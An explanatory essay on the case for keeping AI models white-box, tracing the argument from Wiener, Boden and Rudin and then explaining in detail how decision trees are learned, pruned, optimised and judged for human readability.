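# Human-readable decision trees and the case for keeping AI white-box

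## The proposal and the argument for it

A decision tree is a series of questions about a case that leads to an answer. Computers can learn such trees from data, and if a tree is small, a person can read all of it and check by hand how it treats any case. People cannot do this with most AI systems now in use. Some writers argue that people keep control of the decisions algorithms make only if they can read, at every moment, how those decisions are made. They conclude that AI should stay as "white-box" as possible, and their standard example is the small decision tree.

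The proposal comes from several decades of writing about computers rather than from one founding text. Some of that writing predates machine learning as a working technology.

### Models, features and trees

A model is a procedure that turns facts about a case into a prediction or a decision. These facts, such as a loan applicant's income or the number of links in an email, are called features. People can write a model by hand. An essay in Eurozine describes one that its author wrote in 2008 to stop a Twitter bot from following spammers. The code checked, among other things, whether more than 17 of an account's last 20 tweets contained a link, whether none of the 20 was a reply, and whether the profile included words like "free" or "bargain". It added a point for each yes, subtracted a point for each no, and classified an account with three or more points as a spammer.

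A learned model uses the same sort of features, but nobody fixes in advance how much each one counts. The programmer collects some accounts known to be spam and some known not to be. A learning algorithm adjusts the model until it can tell the two groups apart, and the programmer then tests it on new accounts.

What the finished model looks like inside depends on its type. Here is an invented decision tree for small loans, with three questions:

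- Has the applicant missed a loan payment in the past two years?
  - Yes: do the applicant's savings cover six months of repayments?
    - Yes: approve.
    - No: refuse.
  - No: would repayments take more than 40% of the applicant's income?
    - Yes: refuse.
    - No: approve.

The user starts at the top of the tree and follows the answers. An applicant who has missed no payments, but whose repayments would take 45% of income, is refused after two questions. Each end point is called a leaf, and this tree has four. Its depth, the largest number of questions on any path, is two. The path is also the reason for the decision. The applicant can see that the bank would have approved a smaller loan, and a manager can see how the bank treats everyone else in the same position. People can also use trees without a computer, as emergency crews do when they sort casualties with a tree called START.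 *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024) notes that START is simple enough to memorise and apply in seconds.

A neural network could use the same features differently. It multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple mathematical function to each sum, and passes the output to another layer that does the same. Training adjusts the weights until the final outputs match the known answers. Even a small network can have thousands of weights, and the largest have many billions. Anyone with the file can print them all, but no single weight stands for "too little in savings", and a pattern in the network's decisions may depend on thousands of weights at once.

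A black box is a model whose route from input to output people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. People call neural networks black boxes because they are too complex to follow, even when their makers publish them in full. A decision tree is also a black box if a bank refuses to show it to anyone. A white box is both open to inspection and simple enough to follow. A readable model is one that a person can follow from input to output without a separate explanation. Most of the literature calls such models "interpretable".

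### Early statements

Bau traces the problem back to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". The mathematician Norbert Wiener connected that ignorance with a loss of control. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) reported that checkers programs could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He allowed that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they built. But he argued that criticism is useless if it arrives after the machine has finished its task, so human understanding has to keep pace with the machine's performance.

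Wiener used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who sets a broom to carrying water and cannot make it stop. If the boy had to search his master's library for the right spell, he might drown before he found it. An off switch is not enough on this account, because someone also has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator of an opaque machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who falls over because he can no longer sense his body's position.

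By 1976, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought the danger had arrived in ordinary programs written by hand. Teams built these systems over years and then moved on, so by the time anyone relied on a system, nobody understood all of it. The Eurozine essay quotes the two consequences that worried him: nobody can know the criteria behind the decisions, and nobody can safely change those criteria, since any substantial change is likely to break the system.

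Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, responded to this worry by advising programmers to make their programs "intelligible and explicit", so that when something goes wrong they can see what is happening and what they need to stop (*Social implications of intelligent machines*, Boden, 1977). She wanted them to write comments stating what each procedure is for, and to build programs from modules that can be taken out and examined separately. Her article condenses a chapter of her book *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man*, where she asked whether some ways of writing programs would tend to "keep control in human hands".

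Her example of good behaviour was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infectious diseases and matched a human expert's advice in 75% of cases. MYCIN could explain its advice in as much detail as the doctor wanted, so a doctor who disagreed with a step in the reasoning had rational grounds for rejecting the conclusion.

Boden also saw that readable code can mislead. Programs in PLANNER, a language of the time, were easy to read, but a reader could not predict from the code what they would do, because the language automatically tried any routine that matched the current goal. She imagined such a program with the goal of quieting a screaming baby. It might hit the child, because the information that hitting hurts could be stored inside the hitting routine and become available only when that routine ran.

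Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, and Rory Johnston gave the fullest early version of the proposal in *The Creative Computer* (1984). They warned that computers people could not comprehend would become impossible to control. One of their cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where between 100 and 200 alarms went off within minutes and the confused operators made matters worse. Another was a chess program by Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories, which played the ending of king and queen against king and rook by looking up each move in a table of all four million positions. In theory, the side with the queen wins from nearly every starting position, but at a conference in 1977 two International Masters played that side against the program and failed to win after many attempts. The program kept separating its king from its rook, which chess players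 learn never to do, and when the masters asked why, the only available answer was that the move was in the table.

Michie and Johnston used this example to distinguish two kinds of opacity. Thompson's table was opaque because it held answers and no reasoning. A program that searches millions of possible continuations can print every step, but the printout would be too long for anyone to take in. They called the range between these extremes the "human window", where both the amount of reasoning and the form of the knowledge are on a human scale.

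They accepted that staying inside the window would reduce performance, and thought this worthwhile because machines keep getting cheaper while people do not. They would allow a black box for a program that schedules jobs better than a manager does. For air defence, or any other complex or responsible task, they wanted decisions that were "not only scrutable but refutable". If a warning system reports that twenty missiles are on their way, an officer has to be able to ask what the report is based on.

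### The bank's loan algorithm

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that was in circulation by 2013, illustrates what a tree in particular could offer. In its example, a bank uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues, alleging racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because it deliberately withholds applicants' race from the algorithm, and that this was part of its reason for adopting the system.

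Even so, the bank's approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. Someone then tests the algorithm on ten real applicants whom a separate panel of human judges considers equally qualified. It accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

A model can discriminate by race even when race is not among its inputs. If the bank's model is a complicated neural network, Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it may prove nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, it does so. They say the same of programs produced by simulated evolution. They consider a decision tree much easier for a programmer to inspect, as is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts make which others more probable. An auditor reading the tree might discover that it uses address information and marks down people who were born or used to live in mostly poor areas. Where those areas are also disproportionately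 black, this has much the same effect as marking people down for their race.

In the invented loan tree above, this would show up as a fourth question, something like "Has the applicant ever lived in one of these districts?", with a refusal under "yes". The auditor could point to the line, count the refusals that pass through it, and check how approval rates change without it. In a network, the address might affect the decision through thousands of weights that also carry the effects of income and all the other inputs.

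The approval statistics and the ten test applicants revealed the disparity without anyone looking inside the model, and they would have done so for a neural network too. By reading the tree, the auditor learns the cause, which can then be argued about in court and removed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky claim only that a tree "may enable" the discovery of the cause.

They also do not say that banks should use only decision trees. Transparency is one of several things they think society should expect from an algorithm that takes over human judgment. They also want it to be hard to manipulate and predictable to the people it governs, as courts are when they follow precedent, and they want somebody to be responsible when it fails. They expect something different for AI with more general abilities. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had to give up predicting its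 individual moves to make it play better than they could. They think people would likewise be unable to foresee everything a general AI would do, and so would have to verify what it is trying to do.

### The common view and Rudin's version

In *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, tried to summarize what people in the field commonly believed about transparency. On this view, testing a black box gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, but a transparent system allows further checks. An engineer who can test a network only on some inputs cannot prove that it will do well on all the others. If a system uses explicit rules, experts can also examine the rules themselves. But many of the most powerful methods are among the least transparent. Where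 a failure could kill people, reliability should come before capability, so it makes sense to invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways of making opaque ones clearer.

Muehlhauser offered this as a starting point and raised some doubts. He asked how transparency changes as systems grow, since a system with 200 rules may be easier to follow than one with 100,000. He also wondered whether labels like "logic-based" reliably predict which systems people can understand, and how much that understanding depends on the interface used to inspect them.

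The common view became harder to defend after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors by a wide margin in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. According to Bau, machine learning researchers then realised how much performance they could gain from networks with many layers of internal variables that nobody had designed to be understandable.

The best-known call to return to readable models, at least for some uses, is from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in May 2019, she argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that are readable from the start. She opposed the usual alternative of keeping the black box and adding an explanation afterwards, because she thinks such explanations are often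 unreliable.

Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes in more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks people could follow the formula if the company published it, so COMPAS is a black box only because the formula is secret. She compares it with a machine-learned model that has three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. She reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS.

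Some of Rudin's reasons directly concern control. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider themselves, but she suspects that many do not know this. With an open model, a judge could see the omission and adjust for it. Long questionnaires also make typing errors more likely. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, and a defendant who cannot see the calculation will have difficulty noticing it. Rudin also raises the idea of a law against using black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well.

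### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets out the whole argument in one place. Assembled from their work, it runs:

1. People should keep control of consequential algorithmic decisions.
2. People control such a decision only if they can read how the model reaches it.
3. People can read some models, small decision trees among them.
4. Using readable models costs little accuracy, or an acceptable amount.

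Therefore, people should keep AI as white-box as possible.

The first premise gets little explicit defence, probably because few people would deny it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky come closest to giving a reason. They say that when an algorithm takes over work with a social side, it inherits the requirements society placed on the people who used to do it. They imagine a borrower with a seemingly excellent application whom every bank in the world turns down, and nobody knows why or could find out, even in principle.

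The argument depends mostly on the second premise, that reading a model is necessary, though not necessarily sufficient, for controlling it. A clerk who can read every line of a tree but has no authority to overrule it is therefore not a counterexample. "Control" also covers several different acts in the sources. For Wiener and Boden, it mostly means stopping a machine in time. The doctor who consults MYCIN rejects one piece of advice. The bank's auditor finds a cause and could have it removed, and Rudin's judge corrects for something the score leaves out. According to the premise, all of these acts require seeing how the model got from the facts to the answer.

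The three-question loan tree is enough to establish the more modest claim that people can read some models. That claim holds even if some decision trees are unreadable and some tasks have no readable model.

Michie and Johnston expected readable models to perform worse and accepted the loss. Rudin makes the stronger claim that with well-organised data there is often no significant loss of accuracy. If she is right, even someone who cares only about accuracy has no reason to object to a readable model. If there is a real loss, somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for the control a readable model provides, and the answer may differ between a spam filter and a parole board.

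The words "as possible" in the conclusion allow for tasks that no fully readable model can do well. For those tasks, the proposal is to use the most readable model that will do the job. The conclusion is also broader than the premises. The premises concern consequential decisions, but "AI" covers everything from missile warnings to film recommendations. Michie and Johnston exempted routine tasks, and Rudin wrote only about high-stakes decisions.

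## How a decision tree is learned and read

How a computer learns a decision tree from past cases matters for the claim that readable models lose little accuracy. A small tree may predict badly because no tree of that size does well on the task, or because the learning method missed a better one. The standard method does miss better trees, and until recently its users had no practical way to measure how much better those trees were.

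### Growing a tree one question at a time

Computer scientists call the standard method greedy. At each point it picks the question that looks best right now, and it never goes back to change an earlier choice. James Morgan and John Sonquist published the first version, AID, in 1963, as a way of analysing survey data. Its best-known descendants are CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Leo Breiman and three co-authors published in 1984, and two programs by Ross Quinlan, ID3 (1986) and C4.5 (1993). Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, give the outline they share:

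1. If all the cases in a group had the same outcome, or the tree has reached its size limit, make a leaf that predicts the group's most common outcome.
2. Otherwise, score every question the features allow, and pick the one that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed.
3. Divide the cases by their answers, and start again from step 1 in each group.

A yes/no feature allows only one question, but a numeric feature such as income allows many, because the threshold could go anywhere. CART sorts the values and tries a threshold midway between each pair of neighbouring values, so 100 borrowers with 100 different incomes give 99 candidate questions. It can then score all the thresholds in a single pass through the sorted values, so learning a tree takes about as long as sorting the data.

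The score in step 2 needs a measure of how mixed a group is. CART normally uses Gini impurity. If a share p of the group defaulted, then

Gini = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

This is the chance of getting a random member of the group wrong by guessing at random in proportion to the group's outcomes. It is 0 when everyone had the same outcome and 0.5 when the group divides evenly. ID3 and C4.5 use entropy instead, which comes from information theory:

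Entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is also 0 for a uniform group, and it reaches 1 for an even division.

Suppose a bank has records of 100 borrowers, 40 of whom defaulted. The Gini impurity of the whole group is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48. CART compares two possible first questions:

| First question | Answer | Borrowers | Defaults | Gini | Weighted Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income below $30,000? | Yes | 40 | 28 | 0.42 | |
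| | No | 60 | 12 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Missed a payment? | Yes | 50 | 30 | 0.48 | |
| | No | 50 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The last column averages the two groups in proportion to their size. For income, this is 0.4 × 0.42 + 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.36. The income question leaves the groups less mixed than the missed-payments question does, so CART puts the income question first. Entropy leads to the same choice here, falling from 0.97 to 0.79 with the income question but only to 0.85 with the missed-payments question.

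The program now handles the two income groups separately. Among the 40 low earners, 21 of the 30 who had missed a payment defaulted, as did 7 of the 10 who had not. Both rates are 70%, so asking about missed payments doesn't help predict default in this group. If no other question helps, the group becomes a leaf that predicts default.

Missed payments do matter among the 60 higher earners. Of the 20 who had missed one, 9 defaulted, compared with 3 of the other 40. Splitting the group by missed payments lowers its impurity from 0.32 to 0.26. The program can then split the 20 who had missed a payment by their savings. Of the 10 whose savings covered less than two months of repayments, 8 defaulted, compared with 1 of the 10 who had more.

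Greedy methods need impurity because a question can be useful without immediately reducing mistakes, as the higher earners show. Predicting repayment for all 60 of them is wrong 12 times. The question about missed payments splits them into two groups, but most people in both repaid, so the prediction stays the same and is still wrong 9 + 3 = 12 times. A greedy method that counted mistakes would gain nothing from this question, so it would never get to the one about savings, which brings the mistakes down to 6. Gini and entropy avoid the problem because both are strictly concave, meaning that each forms an arch with no straight stretches when plotted against p. Any question that splits people into groups with different default rates therefore lowers the average impurity, even when no prediction changes.

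### Reading a path as a rule

The finished tree has four leaves:

- Is the applicant's income below $30,000?
  - Yes: predict default (28 of 40 defaulted).
  - No: has the applicant missed a payment?
    - No: predict repayment (3 of 40 defaulted).
    - Yes: do savings cover at least two months of repayments?
      - Yes: predict repayment (1 of 10 defaulted).
      - No: predict default (8 of 10 defaulted).

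Suppose an applicant earns $42,000, has missed one payment, and has enough savings to cover one month of repayments. Her path through the tree gives the rule "If income is at least $30,000, the applicant has missed a payment, and savings cover less than two months of repayments, then predict default." The other branches don't affect her case. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that anyone can rewrite a whole tree as a list of such rules, one for each leaf.

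The numbers at the leaves also help a reader judge how far to trust each rule. The rule that counts against this applicant is based on only ten borrowers. The rule for low earners is based on more data but is wrong for 12 people in 40. A loan officer can see that it would turn away every low earner, whatever their payment record, which the bank may or may not want.

### Stopping and pruning

Unless something stops it, a greedy method can keep splitting until every leaf is uniform. By then many of the questions will reflect accidents of the sample, and the tree will do worse on new borrowers, a problem called overfitting. One remedy is to limit the tree's depth or require a minimum number of cases in each leaf. But stopping early can cut off a useful question that comes after an unpromising one, as the savings question does here.

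CART therefore grows a large tree first and then prunes it. The usual procedure sets a penalty for each leaf, written λ (lambda), and removes a branch if it reduces the error rate by less than the penalty for its extra leaves. The full borrower tree makes 18 mistakes in 100 cases. Replacing everything below "income at least $30,000" with a single leaf would leave the tree with two fewer leaves but raise the number of mistakes to 24. The branch is worth keeping if this 0.06 rise in the error rate is more than 2λ, which means λ is below 0.03.

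The programmer usually chooses λ by cross-validation. They set aside part of the data, learn trees from the rest with different values of λ, test those trees on the part set aside, and repeat with other parts. Some programmers tune only the maximum depth instead of λ. Van der Linden and colleagues advise against this for CART because it produces larger trees.

To decide what to prune, C4.5 treats the training cases at each leaf as a sample and estimates an error rate near the high end of what that sample allows. With the default setting, the estimate is about 13% for a leaf with ten cases and no mistakes, and about 1.4% for one with 100 cases and no mistakes. C4.5 is therefore more likely to prune a branch whose accuracy depends on only a few cases.

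### Where the greedy method fails

Pruning can only remove questions. If the first question was a poor choice, it stays at the top of the tree, and every later question can only split the groups that the first one created.

Suppose an online shop wants to detect fraud, and an order is fraudulent when exactly one of its two addresses, billing and delivery, is abroad. The shop has 100 past orders, 25 for each combination of addresses, so 50 are fraudulent. Splitting the orders by whether the billing address is abroad produces two groups of 50 with 25 frauds in each, so the Gini impurity stays at 0.5. Splitting by the delivery address gives the same result.

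A greedy method that stops when no split helps will return a single leaf, which is right half the time. If it has to split, it may choose an irrelevant feature that happens to correlate with fraud in this sample, such as the day of the week. Yet a tree that splits on both addresses, in either order, makes no mistakes with a depth of only two.

Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, prove that for any depth limit there are data on which a purely greedy method does barely better than chance, while a method that looks ahead classifies almost every case correctly. A theoretical result from 1974 shows that greedy trees can also be larger than necessary, with no limit to how many times larger.

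The same weakness shows up in real data, though usually in milder forms. Rudin, Chen and colleagues compare two trees for Monk 2, a classic test dataset. CART's tree has 16 leaves and 69.4% test accuracy. A program that searched for the best balance of accuracy and size found a tree with 9 leaves and 73.2% test accuracy. Someone who had tried only CART would not have known whether the lower accuracy was due to the problem, the choice of a tree, or the way CART had built it.

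*Transparent AI by Design* (Demirović, 2025) describes a cancer research team that had trained a tree ensemble, which combines many trees into one large model, to predict whether a mutation in a human protein is dangerous. The team also tried single trees, using a method based on CART, but found the results unsatisfactory. Demirović ran an exhaustive search on the same data and found a tree with three questions that did about as well as the ensemble, with both scoring around 93% on F1. (F1 combines the share of dangerous mutations that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.) This is one example, chosen by a developer of the search program, but it shows that a disappointing CART tree is weak evidence against small trees in general.

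### Searching for the best small tree

The alternative is to compare whole trees. An optimal sparse tree is the one with the lowest score among all the trees the user allows, where "sparse" means having few leaves. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, define the score as a measure of error plus a penalty for size. With ordinary mistakes as the measure, it is:

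score = share of training cases the tree gets wrong + λ × number of leaves

For the 100 borrowers, a single leaf that always predicts repayment scores 0.40 + λ. The tree that splits only on income makes 24 mistakes and has two leaves, so it scores 0.24 + 2λ and beats the single leaf if λ is below 0.16. The four-leaf tree scores 0.18 + 4λ and beats the two-leaf tree if λ is below 0.03. If the bank sets λ at 0.01, the three trees score 0.41, 0.26 and 0.22, and an extra leaf must prevent more than one mistake per 100 borrowers to improve the score.

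CART's pruning uses the same kind of penalty on tree size, but it chooses only among pruned versions of one greedy tree. An optimal search also considers trees that start with a different question.

A search for the optimal tree also doesn't need a stand-in like Gini impurity, because it can score each tree directly on what the user cares about. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues tested this on 109 datasets. CART did better with Gini or entropy than when it counted mistakes, while optimal trees did better when the search counted mistakes. A bank worried about discrimination could also ask for the most accurate tree whose approval rates for two groups differ by no more than a set amount. A method that chooses one question at a time can't easily guarantee this, because the difference depends on the whole tree.

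Finding the best tree is difficult because there are so many possible trees. Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that constructing optimal binary decision trees is NP-complete. No known method for such problems always stays reasonably fast as they grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Babbar and colleagues put the worst case on the order of (2k)^d subproblems, where k is the number of yes/no features and d is the depth. With 100 features, that comes to 1.6 billion subproblems at depth four and 320 billion at depth five.

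The theorem does not rule out solving small cases, though, and small trees are the ones people want to read. What makes the search manageable is that each question creates two separate problems. Once the bank has divided its borrowers by income, the best tree for the low earners does not depend on the best tree for the others. Demirović writes the whole search as one formula. Let T(D, d) be the smallest number of mistakes that any tree of depth d or less can make on a set of cases D. Then

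T(D, d) = the minimum, over all questions f, of T(D with answer yes to f, d − 1) + T(D with answer no to f, d − 1)

When d is 0, the tree is a single leaf, and T is the number of cases with the less common outcome. The formula solves the fraud problem, which the greedy method cannot. It scores the billing question by the best tree that could follow it. Asking about delivery next leaves no mistakes on either side, so the total is zero.

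Trying every question at every level would still take far too long. In *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) presented what they describe as the first practical algorithm for finding optimal trees with yes/no features. Lin and colleagues built on it with GOSDT, a program that saves work by storing results and ruling out trees early.

Storing results helps because different sequences of questions often lead to the same group. Asking about income and then missed payments picks out the same 20 borrowers as asking in the opposite order. GOSDT labels each subproblem by the cases in it, so it solves the subproblem for those 20 borrowers only once, however it reached them. This technique is called dynamic programming.

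GOSDT uses bounds to rule out trees early. Suppose λ is 0.01, the best tree so far scores 0.22, and a partly built tree has one finished leaf that already gets 21 of the 100 borrowers wrong. The completed tree will have at least two leaves, so its score will be at least 0.21 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.23. That is worse than 0.22, so GOSDT can discard every possible completion without building any of them. The bounds get tighter when borrowers have identical features but different outcomes, because every tree will be wrong about at least one of them.

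The search ends when the lowest score still possible equals the best score found, which proves that no allowed tree is better. If the user stops it early, GOSDT reports the gap between these two scores, a figure CART does not provide.

The proof covers only the questions the user allowed. Many solvers accept only yes/no features, so the user must first turn income into a few questions such as "below $30,000?", and the best threshold may not be among them. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which one common shortcut for choosing these questions lowers the best achievable training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. Some newer solvers, such as ConTree (2025), can search every threshold directly.

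### What optimal trees gain

For years, researchers disagreed about whether optimal trees were more accurate than those built by CART. A 2017 paper by Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn reported that optimal trees were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate on new cases. A 2021 comparison found that CART was often more accurate. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues attributed the conflict to how the comparisons were set up. The 2017 paper gave both methods the same depth limit. In the 2021 comparison, CART could grow trees to a depth of 30, while one of the optimal methods stopped at depth four and another produced trees averaging no more than 3.4 leaves on any dataset.

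Their own study, the largest comparison so far, used 109 datasets, each with between 250 and 100,000 cases and two possible outcomes. They tuned both methods and gave them the same yes/no features. With equal depth limits, the optimal trees had higher test accuracy than CART's trees, by 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. Without a depth limit, CART was very slightly more accurate than the optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large.

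Some of the authors also developed STreeD, the solver they used, so they had an interest in the outcome. But they also report weaker results. When they repeated the test with the original numbers in place of yes/no features, on the 92 datasets that ConTree could solve within a day, the average gains were similar (1.2 points at depth three and 1.4 at depth four) but not statistically significant. When they scored the trees by balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight, the advantage was clear only at depth three.

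An average gap of one or two points can also hide large differences between datasets. Babbar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the gap reached 10 points on some of them. For someone who wants to read the model, size may matter more than accuracy. On an electricity-price dataset with 10,000 training cases, the two methods were about equally accurate, but the optimal tree had 8 leaves and CART's had more than 100, which would take a person much more work to check.

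More data does not close the gap between CART's greedy method and the optimal one. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues generated artificial cases from a known tree with a depth of three and eight leaves. With enough cases, the optimal method reached 100% test accuracy using eight leaves. Without a depth limit, CART also reached 100%, but it used 11 leaves. Limited to the true depth of three, CART stayed at 98% no matter how many cases it had, because beyond a certain point extra data led it to the same greedy choices.

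A long-standing objection is that a thorough search will find patterns that exist only by chance. The study found this partly true for small datasets when tree size was not tuned. With proper tuning, the optimal trees performed better than CART on artificial data that included deliberately incorrect outcomes.

### What the search costs

CART's big advantage is speed. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues consider optimal trees practical up to depth four with about 250 yes/no features and 100,000 cases, or about 150 features and a million cases. At these sizes STreeD takes minutes at most. Demirović says that some datasets that took hours a few years ago now take seconds.

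Optimal trees remain hard to find at larger depths. Van der Linden, van den Bos and Demirović (2026), in *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees*, compared 18 ways of ordering the search, allowing all possible thresholds for numeric features and 15 minutes per run. At depth three, their new solver was 110 times faster than one from 2022. At larger depths, on almost every dataset, the search ran out of time under every strategy. GOSDT ran out of memory in all their experiments.

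An optimal solver that runs out of time can return a worse tree than a greedy method. *Literati* (2026) includes a test in which CART, a greedy method, took 0.07 seconds to learn a tree of depth six that fitted 91.3% of the training cases. Several optimal solvers ran for the full hour allowed without proving a tree optimal. The best of them found a tree that fitted 92.8%, but another's tree fitted only 61.1%. AxTAO, a local search method that does not guarantee an optimal tree, reached 92.3% in about five seconds.

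Babbar and colleagues noticed that greedy choices hurt a tree most near the top and are usually close to the best available near the leaves. Their program SPLIT therefore searches thoroughly only for the first few questions, and judges each possibility by finishing the tree greedily. On data about bicycle rentals, it took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for GOSDT, and its trees were about as good. A faster version, LicketySPLIT, looks only one question ahead at a time and usually took about a second. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) describes changes that often make it even faster.

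Looking one question ahead is enough for the fraud example. LicketySPLIT would try splitting on the billing address, let the greedy method finish both sides, and find a tree with no mistakes. However, it does not prove that no better tree exists. Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) accept this limitation and use a modified LicketySPLIT for the trees in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, because exact solvers still struggle when there are many features.

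An hour of computing is acceptable for a model that a bank or hospital will use for years, so the number of features is often the more serious obstacle. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues recommend that someone who knows the subject choose or construct a few meaningful features before the search begins. If that person leaves out savings, a proof that the tree is optimal will not show that the bank should have asked about them.

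## What makes a model human-readable

Programs that search for small trees measure readability by the number of leaves, because leaves are easy to count. But a low count is not enough to establish the third premise of the argument for keeping AI white-box, which is that people can actually read some models, including small decision trees. Few would dispute this premise for the four-leaf borrower tree. Whether people can read larger trees and other kinds of model depends on what "read" means, who is reading, and what they want to find out.

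### Three meanings of "transparent"

Researchers often call a model interpretable without saying what they mean. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) concluded that the word covers several different ideas and distinguished three ways a model can be transparent.

A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the facts of a case to the model's output in a reasonable time. In the strictest version, the person can hold the whole model in mind at once. A model is decomposable if each of its parts makes sense on its own, as the question "Is diastolic blood pressure over 150?" does to a doctor. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning method. For linear models, which add up weighted features, mathematicians can prove that training reaches a single solution, even for data nobody has seen yet. Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

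The borrower tree does well on all three, but algorithmic transparency is the least useful of them to someone who wants to control a decision. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of a method that finds the most similar past case and copies its answer. Anyone can understand that procedure, but if the bank has a million past cases, nobody can say what pattern the decisions follow.

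Simulatability is closest to what the proposal needs. Lipton noticed that for a tree it could mean either following the questions on one path to decide a single case or reading every path to understand the whole model. The number of paths can grow much faster than their length. He also denied that any type of model is inherently readable, since a deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

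### Open is not the same as readable

People also use "transparent" for models that are merely public. In a post for MIRI, Muehlhauser quotes a remark that some technically transparent systems are so complex that they might as well be black boxes.

Open-source software may reveal even less. The code for learning decision trees has been public for decades, but an applicant can't use it alone to find out which tree her bank is using, because the tree also depends on the bank's records. A bank could publish its learning program and keep the tree secret. If it published the tree but withheld the records, she could follow the decision but couldn't check that 8 of 10 borrowers at her leaf defaulted.

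Simple parts don't guarantee a readable model either. Each entry in Thompson's chess table is just a position and a move, yet the table defeated two International Masters.

### Who has to read it

Bostrom and Yudkowsky described trees as transparent to inspection by a programmer, which is a low bar. A programmer may be content with a test like "util_6m > 0.83?", but a loan officer needs to know that it checks whether the applicant has used more than 83% of her credit limit over the past six months. The applicant probably also wants to know what she could do about it.

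*Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, gives separate advice for data scientists, business leaders, regulators and end users. Its end users are mostly professionals, such as clinicians and loan officers, who need explanations that require no knowledge of machine learning and fit the way they already work. The paper doesn't treat people affected by decisions as a separate group, but it does say that explanations should be understandable to them.

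The same paper reports research from 2023 in which laypeople trusted an explanation according to how accurately it described the model, while experts in the subject trusted it according to how well it matched what they already believed. This is worrying because an expert who says that a tree "makes sense" may mean that they agree with it.

Readers also need different amounts of the model. The applicant needs only her own path through the tree. An official who is responsible for the bank's policy needs the whole tree, and so does a programmer who wants to change one question without disrupting the rest.

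### Hard cases

A deep decision tree can be readable for an applicant checking her own result but unreadable for an official reviewing the whole tree. A tree of depth 15 can have 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves. The applicant's path has at most 15 questions, so she could check it in a few minutes. At ten seconds per leaf, the official would need 91 hours to review all 32,768.

Depth alone doesn't determine how readable a tree is, because a tree of depth 15 may have only 16 leaves. This happens when one answer to every question ends the path and the other leads to the next question, as in a checklist. A depth limit still caps the number of leaves, and a limit of four questions per path allows at most 16. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) therefore uses a depth limit to keep its trees simulatable.

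A random forest is a set of decision trees that vote on each case. Suppose a forest has 500 trees, with three questions on every path. Anyone can read any one of the trees, but following one applicant through the whole forest means answering 1,500 questions and counting the votes, which takes about two hours at five seconds a question. If the vote were 263 to 237, no single tree's path would explain the result.

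A tree can also be tiny and still be meaningless to the reader. Suppose a tree asks only two questions, "Is component 3 above 0.7?" and "Is component 8 below −1.2?", where each component is a mathematical mixture of 40 facts about the applicant. A person can work out its answer in seconds. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats Lipton's three kinds of transparency as nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable. This tree is a counterexample, at least if simulating a model only means getting the right output. Both properties matter for control, because a judge who can work out the tree's answer still can't argue about whether component 3 should count against someone.

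Familiar features can mislead too. Lipton points out that a linear model may link vaccination with either a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes features for old age, infancy or weak immunity. Someone who reads only the vaccination weight could draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

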